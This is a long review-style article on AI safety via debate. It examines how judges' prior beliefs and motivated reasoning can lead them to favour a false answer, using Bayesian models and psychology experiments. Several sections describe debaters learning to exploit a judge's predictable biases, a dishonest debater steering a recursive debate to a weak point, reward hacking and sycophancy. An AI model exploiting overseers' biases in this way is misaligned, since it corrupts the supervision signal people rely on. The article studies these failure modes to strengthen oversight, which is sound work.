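# Belief-Congruence and Motivated Reasoning in Human and Model Judges of Debates

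## Debate, its judges and their prior views

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. Courts have long used versions of this procedure. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also studied it as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In this research, the advocates are usually language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the judge is a person or a weaker model.

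Most judges have some view of the question before the debate begins. People tend to rate an argument more highly when they already accept its conclusion, and language models used as judges show related tendencies. On contested questions, an advocate for the wrong answer could therefore win just by repeating what the judge already believes.

### How debate works as supervision

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will teach the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives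 the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it how it will run. This is an example of scalable oversight, the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour themselves. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, summarise one proposed solution, which is to have a second, equally superhuman system point out the flaws in what the first one produces.

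The proposal goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which described debate as a game. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The judge's verdict is the training signal, and each agent is trained to maximise its chance of winning. After training, developers can skip the debate and take the answer directly.

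"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. At each step the judge learns something they would not have thought to ask about. The exchange follows a single line of dispute, so it stays short even when a full list of considerations would be very long.

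For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some number so enormous that nobody can recount them. If Bob says the total is wrong, Alice must give separate counts for the two halves of the range, and Bob must say which half contains the error. They keep halving until they disagree about one number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues considered an idealised judge, a computer program that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a reasonably fast one). They proved that, with perfect play, debate before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

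No such proof covers human judges. For them the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the 2018 paper leaves it to experiments to settle whether this holds in each setting. The paper also identifies the judge's prior views as a threat. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The judge could then get the last step wrong even after the debaters have repeatedly halved their disagreement.

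Researchers have since used debate in real training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model write solutions to mathematics problems and then, under different instructions, argue that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With rewards of this kind, training can teach the debaters to exploit a mistake that the judge makes regularly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make a similar point about human supervision in general in *AI alignment is a human problem*, and put biased and context-sensitive judgement first in their list of five bottlenecks.

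### Consultancy, the usual comparison

In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, to a judge who may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and doubled the consultant's text limit so that each round contained about as much argument as a round of debate. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy is then an estimate of what the opposing debater contributes.

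They also chose consultancy because it roughly matches training on human feedback, where a single expert tries to win the approval of someone who cannot check the answer. Consultancy makes the dishonest version of this explicit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, so consultancy also resembles ordinary use.

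Consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, though. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and a real assistant may well be right more often. They therefore added direct answering, in which the judge decides without help. If debate beats consultancy but not direct answering, the judge might have done as well by ignoring the advocates.

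The 2018 proposal lets both agents choose their answers, and they may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign the sides, so one debater always has to defend a false answer.

The early experiments mostly used judges who had no prior views on the questions. Michael and colleagues asked about little-known science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of their debates the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the arguments, but we learn very little from it about judges who already have an opinion. Later studies included such judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI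 Models Do Not*, arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about a scientific or technological topic.

### Where a preferred answer comes from

A judge's prior belief is what the judge thinks is true before hearing the arguments, held with some degree of confidence. The preferred answer is the one the judge leans towards beforehand. The two often coincide, but a judge can also lean towards an answer because of desire or group loyalty.

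A cook who has always thought that searing a steak seals in the juices will lean towards that answer when a guest disputes it, even with nothing at stake. This is a lean from belief. When the cook rates an argument as better because its conclusion agrees with that belief, psychologists speak of a belief-congruence effect. Confirmation bias, as the term is used here, means giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. (Some authors stretch it to cover the search for evidence as well.)

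Desirability bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one hopes is true. Unlike bias toward prior beliefs, it doesn't require an existing opinion. Someone who has fallen in love with a house wants the crack in its wall to be harmless, even if they had no opinion about cracks before seeing it.

A football supporter watching a replay of a tackle might see a foul or a fair challenge depending on which team the tackler plays for. This is an example of identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in a way that keeps one in line with one's group. Motivated reasoning is the wider term for weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, and not only an accurate one.

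In real disputes these sources are hard to separate, since people usually want their beliefs to be true and tend to have friends who share them. The speaker's identity may add to the lean. Liu and Moore (2025) worry that people will dismiss an AI system as unreliable when it challenges their beliefs and trust it as independent when it agrees with them.

A judge can reasonably bring a prior belief to a debate, and one with good grounds for doubting a claim should demand more from an argument in its favour. The judge errs by giving the preferred answer more credit than those grounds and the new arguments warrant, and a formal model can define exactly when this happens. A broadly correct belief does not guarantee correct verdicts. Rahman and colleagues note that people who rightly think masks protect against COVID-19 may still struggle with narrower claims, such as that homemade cloth masks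 block less than surgical ones.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the motive to be accurate from the motive to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion are more likely to use the beliefs and strategies that seem most likely to produce it. But they can reach that conclusion only if they can construct a justification that looks reasonable. This leaves some hope that debate can work with biased judges, because the opposing debater has a strong incentive to rebut the justification.

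### Ratings, belief change and verdicts

Studies of biased judges measure different things, and a result about one often gets quoted as if it were about another.

In some studies, participants rate the strength of an argument. In others, researchers record participants' confidence before and after they see the evidence, to measure how far their beliefs move. The main contrast in these studies is between parallel updating, in which people with opposing views move in the same direction by similar amounts, and attitude polarization, in which the same evidence drives them further apart. In a third group, researchers check whether the final verdict is right, which requires a question with a known answer.

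A judge can be biased in rating arguments and still reach the right verdict. Suppose a judge marks arguments out of ten and always adds two points to the side they prefer. The preferred answer is false, and a fair reader would give its case a 4 and the opposing case an 8. The biased judge marks them 6 and 8 and still picks the true answer. If the fair marks were 6 and 7, the judge would mark them 8 and 7 and pick the false one. The bias therefore changes the verdict only when the true case is ahead by less than the bonus. When the preferred answer is true, the same bias protects the judge from a clever advocate on the other side.

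A judge's beliefs can also change without changing the verdict. If a debate lowers a judge's confidence in a false answer from 90% to 55%, the judge has learned a good deal, but the number of correct verdicts stays the same.

Two procedures can produce the same accuracy even when one leads many more judges to abandon the right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer. Under one procedure, 6 of those 60 switch to the wrong answer and 12 of the other 40 switch to the right one, so 66 end up correct. Under another, 20 switch to the wrong answer and 26 to the right one. Again 66 end up correct, but a third of the judges who started with the right answer have abandoned it. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues therefore look at total accuracy alongside switches from wrong to right, called beneficial reversals, and from right to wrong, called harmful reversals.

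### Errors that depend on the judge's view, and errors that do not

A judge with no opinion can still make predictable mistakes, such as favouring the longer speech. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to rely on the information the judge had seen first. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Overall, the rewrites shifted human verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers left out confirmation bias because they thought it was hard to induce through text alone.

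Either debater can gain an advantage by writing at length, so a rule can remove that advantage for both. When Kenton and colleagues trained their critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all prompts. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but somewhat restricted what the critic could explain. No such rule removes a judge's bias towards the judge's own preferred answer. This bias helps only one debater, and which one depends on the judge.

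Pooling verdicts can offset the effect of judges' prior views if the judges lean in opposite directions, but not if they favor the same answer. Nor does pooling correct a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long speeches. According to Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and can amplify error when the jurors share a bias.

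Debaters can also find a judge's weak points without being told what they are. In the small experiment in the 2018 paper, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9%. The lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because a 4 was easy to pass off as a 9.

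### Model judges

A model judge is a language model used as the judge. Human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues already expected that models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. In experiments, model judges also stand in for people. Researchers can run these experiments without settling whether a model wants anything or belongs to any group. They treat a model's prior belief as the answer it gives before it receives any arguments, together with its stated confidence. Researchers can also write a belief into the model's instructions, but a model that then sticks to the belief may just be following instructions.

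Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user appears to believe or want, may make a model judge lean towards the user's preferred answer and away from the one it would have given unprompted. Both model and human judges can fail in two opposite ways. They can hold to a first answer, or strengthen it, more than the evidence warrants (entrenchment), or give up a first answer under pressure without good evidence (capitulation).

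### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models show how large a judge's bias towards a prior view must be to overturn a correct verdict, but not how large it is in actual judges. Rating experiments can measure this bias by comparing how people who agree and people who disagree with a conclusion rate the same argument, though participants usually do not give a verdict. Belief-change experiments show whether people with opposing views move closer together or further apart after reading both sides. Many of these experiments use political questions with no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell who moved towards the truth.

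Mock trials let researchers change one feature of a case and hold the rest constant. Court records cover cases with real stakes and real deliberation, but usually nobody knows for certain whether the defendant did it. Experiments with AI debaters come closest to the intended use, since the researchers know the right answer and can record the judge's view before and after the debate. However, these experiments use questions that somebody has already settled, while debate is meant for questions that nobody can easily check.

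Tests of model judges are easy to repeat. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by models, compared with 507 by people. However, the results are specific to the models tested, and developers replace models quickly. Researchers who study pooled verdicts test whether a group can judge better than its individual members. They compare simple majority votes with methods such as bridging aggregation, which combines ratings and gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other than to approval from one side.

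## What a simple model says when judges favour their own answer

A judge who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an answer by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is true divided by its probability if the answer is false.

Suppose a judge's preferred answer is false, but the judge gives it a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. The debate then supplies evidence that favours the truth 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by four leaves about 0.58 to 1, a probability of 0.37, so the judge correctly rules against the preferred answer.

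Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes a partial discount easy to describe. The judge starts with log-odds of ln(7/3), about 0.85, in favour of the false answer, and the evidence shifts them by ln 4, about 1.39, the other way. A second judge has the same prior belief but counts only half the log-weight of unwelcome evidence. The shift is then only 0.69, too small to cancel the prior, so this judge ends with a probability of 0.54 for the false answer and rules wrongly.

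The verdict flips at the weight where the two cancel, which is 0.85/1.39, or about 0.61. A judge who gives unwelcome evidence more than 61% of its proper weight gets this case right, and one who gives it less gets it wrong. The flip point depends heavily on how confident the judge was to begin with:

| Prior belief in the false answer | Unbiased judge ends at | Half-weight judge ends at | Weight at which the verdict flips |
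|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

At 0.8 even the unbiased judge ends up undecided, and above 0.8 it rules wrongly. Some wrong verdicts can therefore come from a bad starting point and too little evidence, without any bias.

*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) presents a closely related model of voters. In it, a biased partisan takes good news about a politician at face value but shrinks each piece of bad news by a factor below 1.

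The 4 to 1 in the example is the net result of a debate, and a biased judge discounts only one side of it. If the honest advocate's arguments are worth 8 to 1 and the opponent's 2 to 1, an unbiased judge still ends at 0.37, but the half-weight judge now ends at 0.62, and the flip point rises to 0.74. With arguments worth 40 to 1 and 10 to 1, it rises to 0.85. The flip point is (L + C)/U, where L is the judge's initial lean, C the evidence for the preferred answer and U the evidence against it, all in logarithms. When both advocates make stronger arguments but the net result stays the same, a smaller bias is enough to produce the wrong verdict.

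Longer debates can also help. If every round brings fresh arguments worth 8 to 1 for the truth and 2 to 1 against it, the half-weight judge moves towards the truth each time and reaches the right verdict after three rounds. A judge who gives unwelcome evidence less than a third of its weight moves further from the truth with every round.

Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, measured weights of this kind. He asked 990 American adults how likely various political statements were to be true, such as that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012. A computer then gave them signals that a statement was true or false, which they knew were right three times in four. Each signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, and a payment rule rewarded people for reporting their real beliefs. They gave signals that agreed with their first belief about 1.06 times the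 proper weight, which Hill could not distinguish from the proper weight itself, and gave signals that disagreed 0.59 times the proper weight.

That is just under the flip point of 0.61, so with this factor alone the judge in the example would end at 0.51 and narrowly rule the wrong way. However, Hill's participants also underweighted their own earlier beliefs, by a factor of 0.60 when the signal was unwelcome. With both factors, the judge ends at 0.42 and rules correctly. I am not very confident that these numbers apply to debates, because a reluctant judge can find many more reasons to discount an argument than a signal of known reliability.

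### From one judge to many

A similar calculation works for a group. Let p be the share of judges who start with the right answer, r the harmful reversal rate among them, and q the beneficial reversal rate among the rest. Accuracy after the debate is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q.

Suppose debate corrects 35% of the judges who start out wrong (q = 0.35) and misleads 10% of those who start out right (r = 0.10). These values are illustrative, though experiments with human judges have measured real ones. Debate raises accuracy only if it corrects more judges than it misleads, so (1 − p)q must exceed pr, where p is the share of judges who start out right. This holds when p is below q/(q + r), or about 0.78. If 78 of 100 judges start out right, about eight switch in each direction and the total stays about the same. If 90 start out right, debate lowers the number to between 84 and 85.

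On this measure, debate helps most when most judges start out wrong. If only 20% begin with the right answer, 46% end with it, which an experimenter would report as a large gain. But the honest debater still loses 54% of the debates. With these rates, the honest debater wins fewer than half of the debates when p is below about 0.27.

This matters for training because only the winner is rewarded, and the reward doesn't depend on how many judges changed their minds. On questions where more than about 73% of judges prefer the false answer, a debater earns more reward by giving that answer. In the original proposal, both agents choose which answer to defend, so both could learn to give the popular false one. Neither agent would then argue for the true answer, and the 35% of mistaken judges who might have changed their minds would not hear the case for it.

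Below the 73% threshold, the honest debater still wins more often than not, even when most judges start out wrong. If q were above 0.5 and r below 0.5, the honest debater would win most debates however many judges started out wrong.

Entrenchment makes it harder for the honest debater to win from a minority start, even when it affects all judges equally. Suppose judges become half as willing to switch in either direction, so that q is 0.175 and r is 0.05. Debate still raises accuracy whenever fewer than 78% of judges start on the right side, because the ratio of the two rates has not changed. But to win a majority, the honest debater needs about 42% of judges on the right side at the start, instead of 27%. A study that checked only whether debate improved accuracy could easily miss this change.

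Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, describe how debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge even when the persuasive answer is not the true one. Model judges have the same problem. Training a model against its own verdicts works only if those verdicts track correctness, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons.

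Kenton and colleagues found that adding an opposing debater reduces how often a model in training fools its judge. In the formula, a good opponent can raise q and lower r, but can't change p, because the judges already hold their views when the debate begins. Developers could change p by choosing judges with different starting views, if they can find them.

### What theorists assume about the judge

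Much of the theory of debate concerns judges who have limited time or computing power but no bias. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes "feature debates", in which the world is a long list of features and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns truthfully revealing one feature each. The judge knows the correct prior probability of every possible world and updates correctly on each feature, but hears only N arguments from each side.

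If the answer depends on at most N features, debate leads to the truth, because the honest debater can reveal them all alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as possible. For example, if the question is whether every feature in a set has the value 1, and they all do, the honest debater has to reveal every one, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The judge's estimate then drops to zero and stays there until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fix.

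Kovařík and Carey also analysed debates in which each argument is independent evidence. In these debates, the judge's final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the N strongest arguments for the answer, minus the weight of the N strongest against it. The unbiased judge with a prior of 0.7 did the same calculation, discounting neither side. Such a judge can be wrong only because nobody had time to present some of the evidence, whereas a judge who discounts one side may still be wrong after hearing all of it.

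They leave biased judges to future work and suggest modelling them with a wrong prior. If the prior is wrong only about the answer, it biases the judge by a fixed amount, which enough evidence will overcome. A wrong prior about how the arguments bear on the answer can do as much damage as a discount. They warn in a footnote that the failures they found in worst-case worlds "might become the norm with a biased judge".

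Later theorists have focused on recursive debate, in which debaters break a hard problem into simpler subproblems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe the theoretical goal as a protocol that guarantees correct human judgements on problems as complex as possible. In the version described by *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), debaters split a claim into subclaims, then split those again, and an oracle answers the questions at the bottom. Splitting each claim into three over five levels produces 243 questions at the bottom. A good protocol avoids checking most of them because the debaters point to the ones that matter.

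This saves a lot of work, but it also lets a debater choose where to test the judge. As a rough illustration, suppose a claim is true only if all 243 bottom-level claims are true, and they are. If the judge wrongly rejects a random 1% of true claims, there is about a 91% chance that it rejects at least one of the 243. A dishonest debater who can predict which one can steer the debate there and win.

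A judge's prior beliefs are stable, and a debater can often guess them. Random lapses would be much less dangerous, because nobody could predict them and asking the judge again would often correct them.

### When it is reasonable to discount unwelcome evidence

So far the discount has counted as an error, but some discounting is reasonable. Gerber and Green give the example of a manager who hears from a dozen colleagues that an employee does poor work, and then from one more that the employee is very capable. The manager had no prior reason to trust this last colleague less than the others, but can now reasonably suspect that the colleague is a poor judge of work or happened to see the employee on an unusually good day. A source that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be mistaken than one that agrees with it.

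This reasoning is correct, but it is easy to apply twice. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a claim and an expert denies it. The judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the expert is competent, in which case the expert is always right. Otherwise the expert guesses. The denial has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is false and 0.1 if it is true, so it favours falsehood 9 to 1. This cancels the judge's prior odds, so the judge should end at 50%. The judge's probability that the expert is competent should also fall, from 80% to 44%.

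Both changes are right. A judge errs by using the lower figure of 44% to weigh the same denial again. The denial then seems to favour falsehood by only 2.6 to 1, and the judge stays 78% sure of the claim. The judge has counted the prior twice, first as the starting point and then as a reason to distrust the evidence against it. The lower trust is appropriate when the expert speaks about unrelated matters, but it can't justify a further discount on the statement that produced it.

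Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) offer a stronger defence in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. They showed that two people can follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and move in opposite directions. This can happen only if they disagree about how probable the evidence is under each answer, which is possible when a third factor also affects the evidence and they hold different views about that factor. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning, but they disagree about who is the stronger player because they disagree about who is playing white.

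Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree. She also thinks that studies usually find the truth when the expert consensus is right, and are equally likely to go either way when it is wrong. Conflicting results therefore suggest to her that the consensus is wrong and she is right, so her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite beliefs, becomes more confident that the death penalty does not deter crime. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the real participants reasoned like this, only that the data cannot rule it out.

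This defence has a limit, which Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. A standard Bayesian's current belief must equal their best estimate of their later belief. Alice meets this condition because, although two studies against deterrence would have lowered her confidence to about 54% and two in favour would have raised it to 96%, the average over everything she might have read is still 80%. A judge violates the condition if they can predict that debates will generally strengthen their existing view. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst concludes that predictable polarization is irrational under the standard assumptions, whatever people's background beliefs. Dorst rejects those assumptions and thinks predictable polarization can be rational.

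The argument from credibility is also weaker in a debate with assigned sides. When a newspaper contradicts a well-founded belief, that is some evidence that the newspaper is unreliable. But when a debater contradicts one because the experimenter assigned that side, their side is no evidence about their competence. The judge can still reasonably doubt a surprising, unsupported assertion, but shouldn't extend that doubt to quotations or reasoning that the judge can check.

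### Why experiments struggle to tell the difference

People can rate unwelcome evidence poorly and still take it into account, as Gerber and Green's model shows. Suppose a voter rates a politician's corruption at 2, and then a report puts it at 10. The voter considers the report as reliable as their own estimate, with a standard deviation of 2 for each, so Bayes' rule puts the new estimate halfway between them, at 6. The voter would now see only about a 0.2% chance that the politician is as corrupt as the report claims. They could therefore honestly call the report unconvincing even though it tripled their estimate.

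Measuring belief change avoids this problem, but researchers must still measure or assume how probable people thought the evidence was under each answer. Otherwise, as Hill notes, any pattern of learning is consistent with Bayes' rule. Gerber and Green's test compares people who start with equal uncertainty and give the source equal credibility. If the same information changes their beliefs by different amounts, that is evidence of bias. Many of the experiments they reviewed did not control for prior information or preferences, so the results could not show whether people were biased.

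Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a similar objection to two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, they keep the information fixed and vary which party endorses it. Both designs change other things that affect reasoning, so random assignment does not isolate the effect of motivation. A conclusion that goes against a reader's politics may be less welcome and also less plausible given the reader's other beliefs. An endorsement from the other party may threaten a reader's loyalties, or it may come from people the reader has found unreliable before.

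Participants in Hill's experiment had less reason to doubt the source, because they were told how reliable the signals were and a computer generated them without regard to politics. They still gave unwelcome signals a little over half the weight of welcome ones. Reasonable doubt about the source does not easily explain this, unless some participants disbelieved what the experimenter told them about the computer. The result does not show what motivated them, though, since a person may cling to a first belief without wanting it to be true. Party members were no more biased than independents once Hill took their initial beliefs into account.

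## Experiments on how people rate arguments they agree with

The quality of a written argument is much more open to disagreement than that of a computer signal that is right three times in four. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) compared how much people's ratings of political arguments depended on whether they already accepted the conclusion and on how good the argument was.

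In the first of three experiments, Americans rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. They then read one short argument about each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. Half the arguments supported the claim and half opposed it.

The researchers wrote good and bad arguments for each side. The good ones drew mostly on a non-partisan website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and offered statistics or causal explanations. One cited a US gun homicide rate 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. The bad ones reached the same conclusions by restating the claim or appealing to authority, popularity or tradition. According to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, the researchers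 first had 49 other people compare the versions side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, and arguments for their own view above arguments against it. Hedrih puts the second difference at roughly three times the first, and Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) put it at about 2.5 times in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*.

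Stating their beliefs first might have led people to think that those beliefs should affect their ratings, so half of the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments first. The results were the same.

The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument, appeals to authority and inconsistent arguments. The appeals to authority rested on a well-known figure's endorsement. The inconsistent arguments opened and closed with evidence for their conclusion but had evidence against it in the middle. Participants preferred good arguments to inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones to appeals to authority. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants still gave the higher rating to the version that matched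 their own politics.

### How large the effect is

The 2024 paper replicated these results with 152 Americans, using arguments that were all 75 words long. Good arguments scored 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 above appeals to authority. With each step up the belief scale, ratings rose by 0.30 points for arguments supporting the claim and fell by 0.35 for arguments opposing it. Over the whole scale, the belief-congruence effect was about 1.95 points, a third larger than the largest effect of argument quality.

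This result depends partly on the design, which compares the gap between people at opposite ends of the belief scale with the penalties for whichever flaws the researchers chose to put into the arguments. The belief effect was 1.3 times the penalty for appealing to authority, but 2.5 times the penalty for inconsistency. If the flaws had been more serious, argument quality would probably have had the larger effect. People who mildly accept a claim and people who mildly reject it are only two steps apart on the scale, and the belief effect between them is about 0.65 points, which is smaller than the penalty for either flaw.

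A further experiment with 112 people, reported in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), tested whether an argument readers agree with seems stronger because it reminds them of other supporting facts. If so, readers should remember more of what it contained and also falsely remember supporting statements that it did not contain. The experiment found a belief effect of 1.2 points and a quality effect of 0.68, but a surprise memory test did not consistently show the predicted memory pattern.

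The effect also appears outside the United States. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) gave 840 British adults arguments about immigration in two experiments. People favourable to immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants preferred the anti-immigrant arguments. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it does not show whether belief outweighed quality in these experiments too.

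Deans-Browne worked on all of these studies, so they are not independent replications. But the 2024 paper cites an older experiment by Stanovich and West, who used one-sentence arguments that eight philosophers had also rated. In that experiment too, people's beliefs predicted their ratings better than argument quality did.

In both the 2024 and 2025 experiments, agreeing with a conclusion did not make people worse at telling good arguments from bad. The gap between their ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same whatever they believed. In an earlier analysis, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, the results depended on the statistical method. One method showed no relationship between the strength of people's beliefs and how well they distinguished good arguments from bad, while the other showed that they did this better as their beliefs grew stronger.

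### Searching for flaws

People may look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that readers automatically recall some of their own beliefs about an argument's subject. In their account, readers whose beliefs conflict with the conclusion deliberately search memory for material that would undermine the argument, and they rate it lower because of what they find. Readers who agree with the conclusion skip this search and take the argument more or less at face value.

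Edwards and Smith asked 54 students to rate 14 arguments on seven issues, four to six weeks after the students had reported their beliefs. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. On five of the issues, students rated arguments that contradicted their beliefs about half as strong as arguments that supported them, and spent longer reading them. They also produced more refutations when asked to list their thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with. The two exceptions were random alcohol checks on drivers and death sentences for murderers under 16, which Edwards and Smith thought were less familiar issues.

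The extra reading time and thoughts are the best evidence for a deliberate search. If people simply knew more facts on their own side, they should recall about as much whichever argument they read.

In a second experiment, 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty read one argument for abolishing it. Among those who disagreed with the argument, students with strong feelings rated it lower than students with weaker ones. They also listed more refutations, but often repeated the same objection in different words.

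Edwards and Smith think some of this behaviour is rational, because looking for flaws takes effort and is more likely to succeed when the conclusion is improbable. But someone who repeats an objection shouldn't count it twice.

Later evidence on the role of deliberation is less clear. *Reasoning about climate change* compared people's intuitive responses to climate arguments with their responses after deliberation. It found no evidence that specifically supported the theory that people deliberate to defend their side. For arguments against climate change, the results were consistent with a rival theory that people deliberate to check whether a claim fits their other beliefs. For arguments in favour, deliberation had no detectable effect.

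### Taber and Lodge on motivated scepticism

The best-known work of this kind is Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), which reports two studies, with 126 and 136 students, on affirmative action and gun control. Students reported their attitudes, rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it, and then reported their attitudes again. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed.

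Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They mentally argued against opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they sought out sources likely to agree with them.

The bias was larger among students who held stronger attitudes or knew more about politics. This may be because knowledgeable people have more objections ready. If so, choosing well-informed judges for a debate could make the bias worse, at least on subjects where they already have strong opinions.

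Taber and Lodge also reported attitude polarization. After reading a balanced set of arguments, students held more extreme versions of their original attitudes, and the effect was strongest among the same two groups. Taber and Lodge compared attitudes before and after the reading, which was an improvement on Lord, Ross and Lepper's reliance on participants' own accounts of how their views had changed. But Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, point out that many other controlled experiments had failed to find polarization, and that the few that found it used highly charged issues.

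They also argue that political science students had probably seen the standard arguments about gun control before. Some may have weighed them fairly, reached a view, and then, in the experiment, given high ratings to the arguments that had persuaded them. Those ratings would look biased even though the students had reasoned fairly. This could also explain why the most knowledgeable students appeared the most biased.

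Stanley and colleagues asked 3,001 people about less familiar subjects, including fracking, animal testing and the gold standard. Participants chose a side, then rated reasons and said whether they had considered each one before. They still preferred reasons for their own side after the researchers accounted for whether the reasons were new to them, how much they said they knew and how they had made their first choice. So earlier deliberation does not seem to explain the whole effect, although these checks rely on people remembering what they had considered.

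### What a rating of strength measures

A bigger difficulty is that people can reasonably disagree about what makes an argument good. If a good argument is one likely to lead to the truth, a false conclusion counts against an argument. A physicist who reads a proof that perpetual motion is possible can call it a bad argument before finding the mistake. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues accept that an effect of prior beliefs need not be irrational, and cite a Bayesian model in which beliefs should influence how strong an argument seems.

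The experiment with nearly identical sentences shows that participants' beliefs about the conclusion affected their ratings. But someone who sensibly counted the truth of the conclusion as part of an argument's quality would have given the same ratings.

Clearer instructions help keep participants from interpreting the question too loosely. Edwards and Smith explicitly told students that strength meant how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether the conclusion was true. In the 2025 experiment, participants had to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Both studies still found large belief effects, so a loose reading of the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

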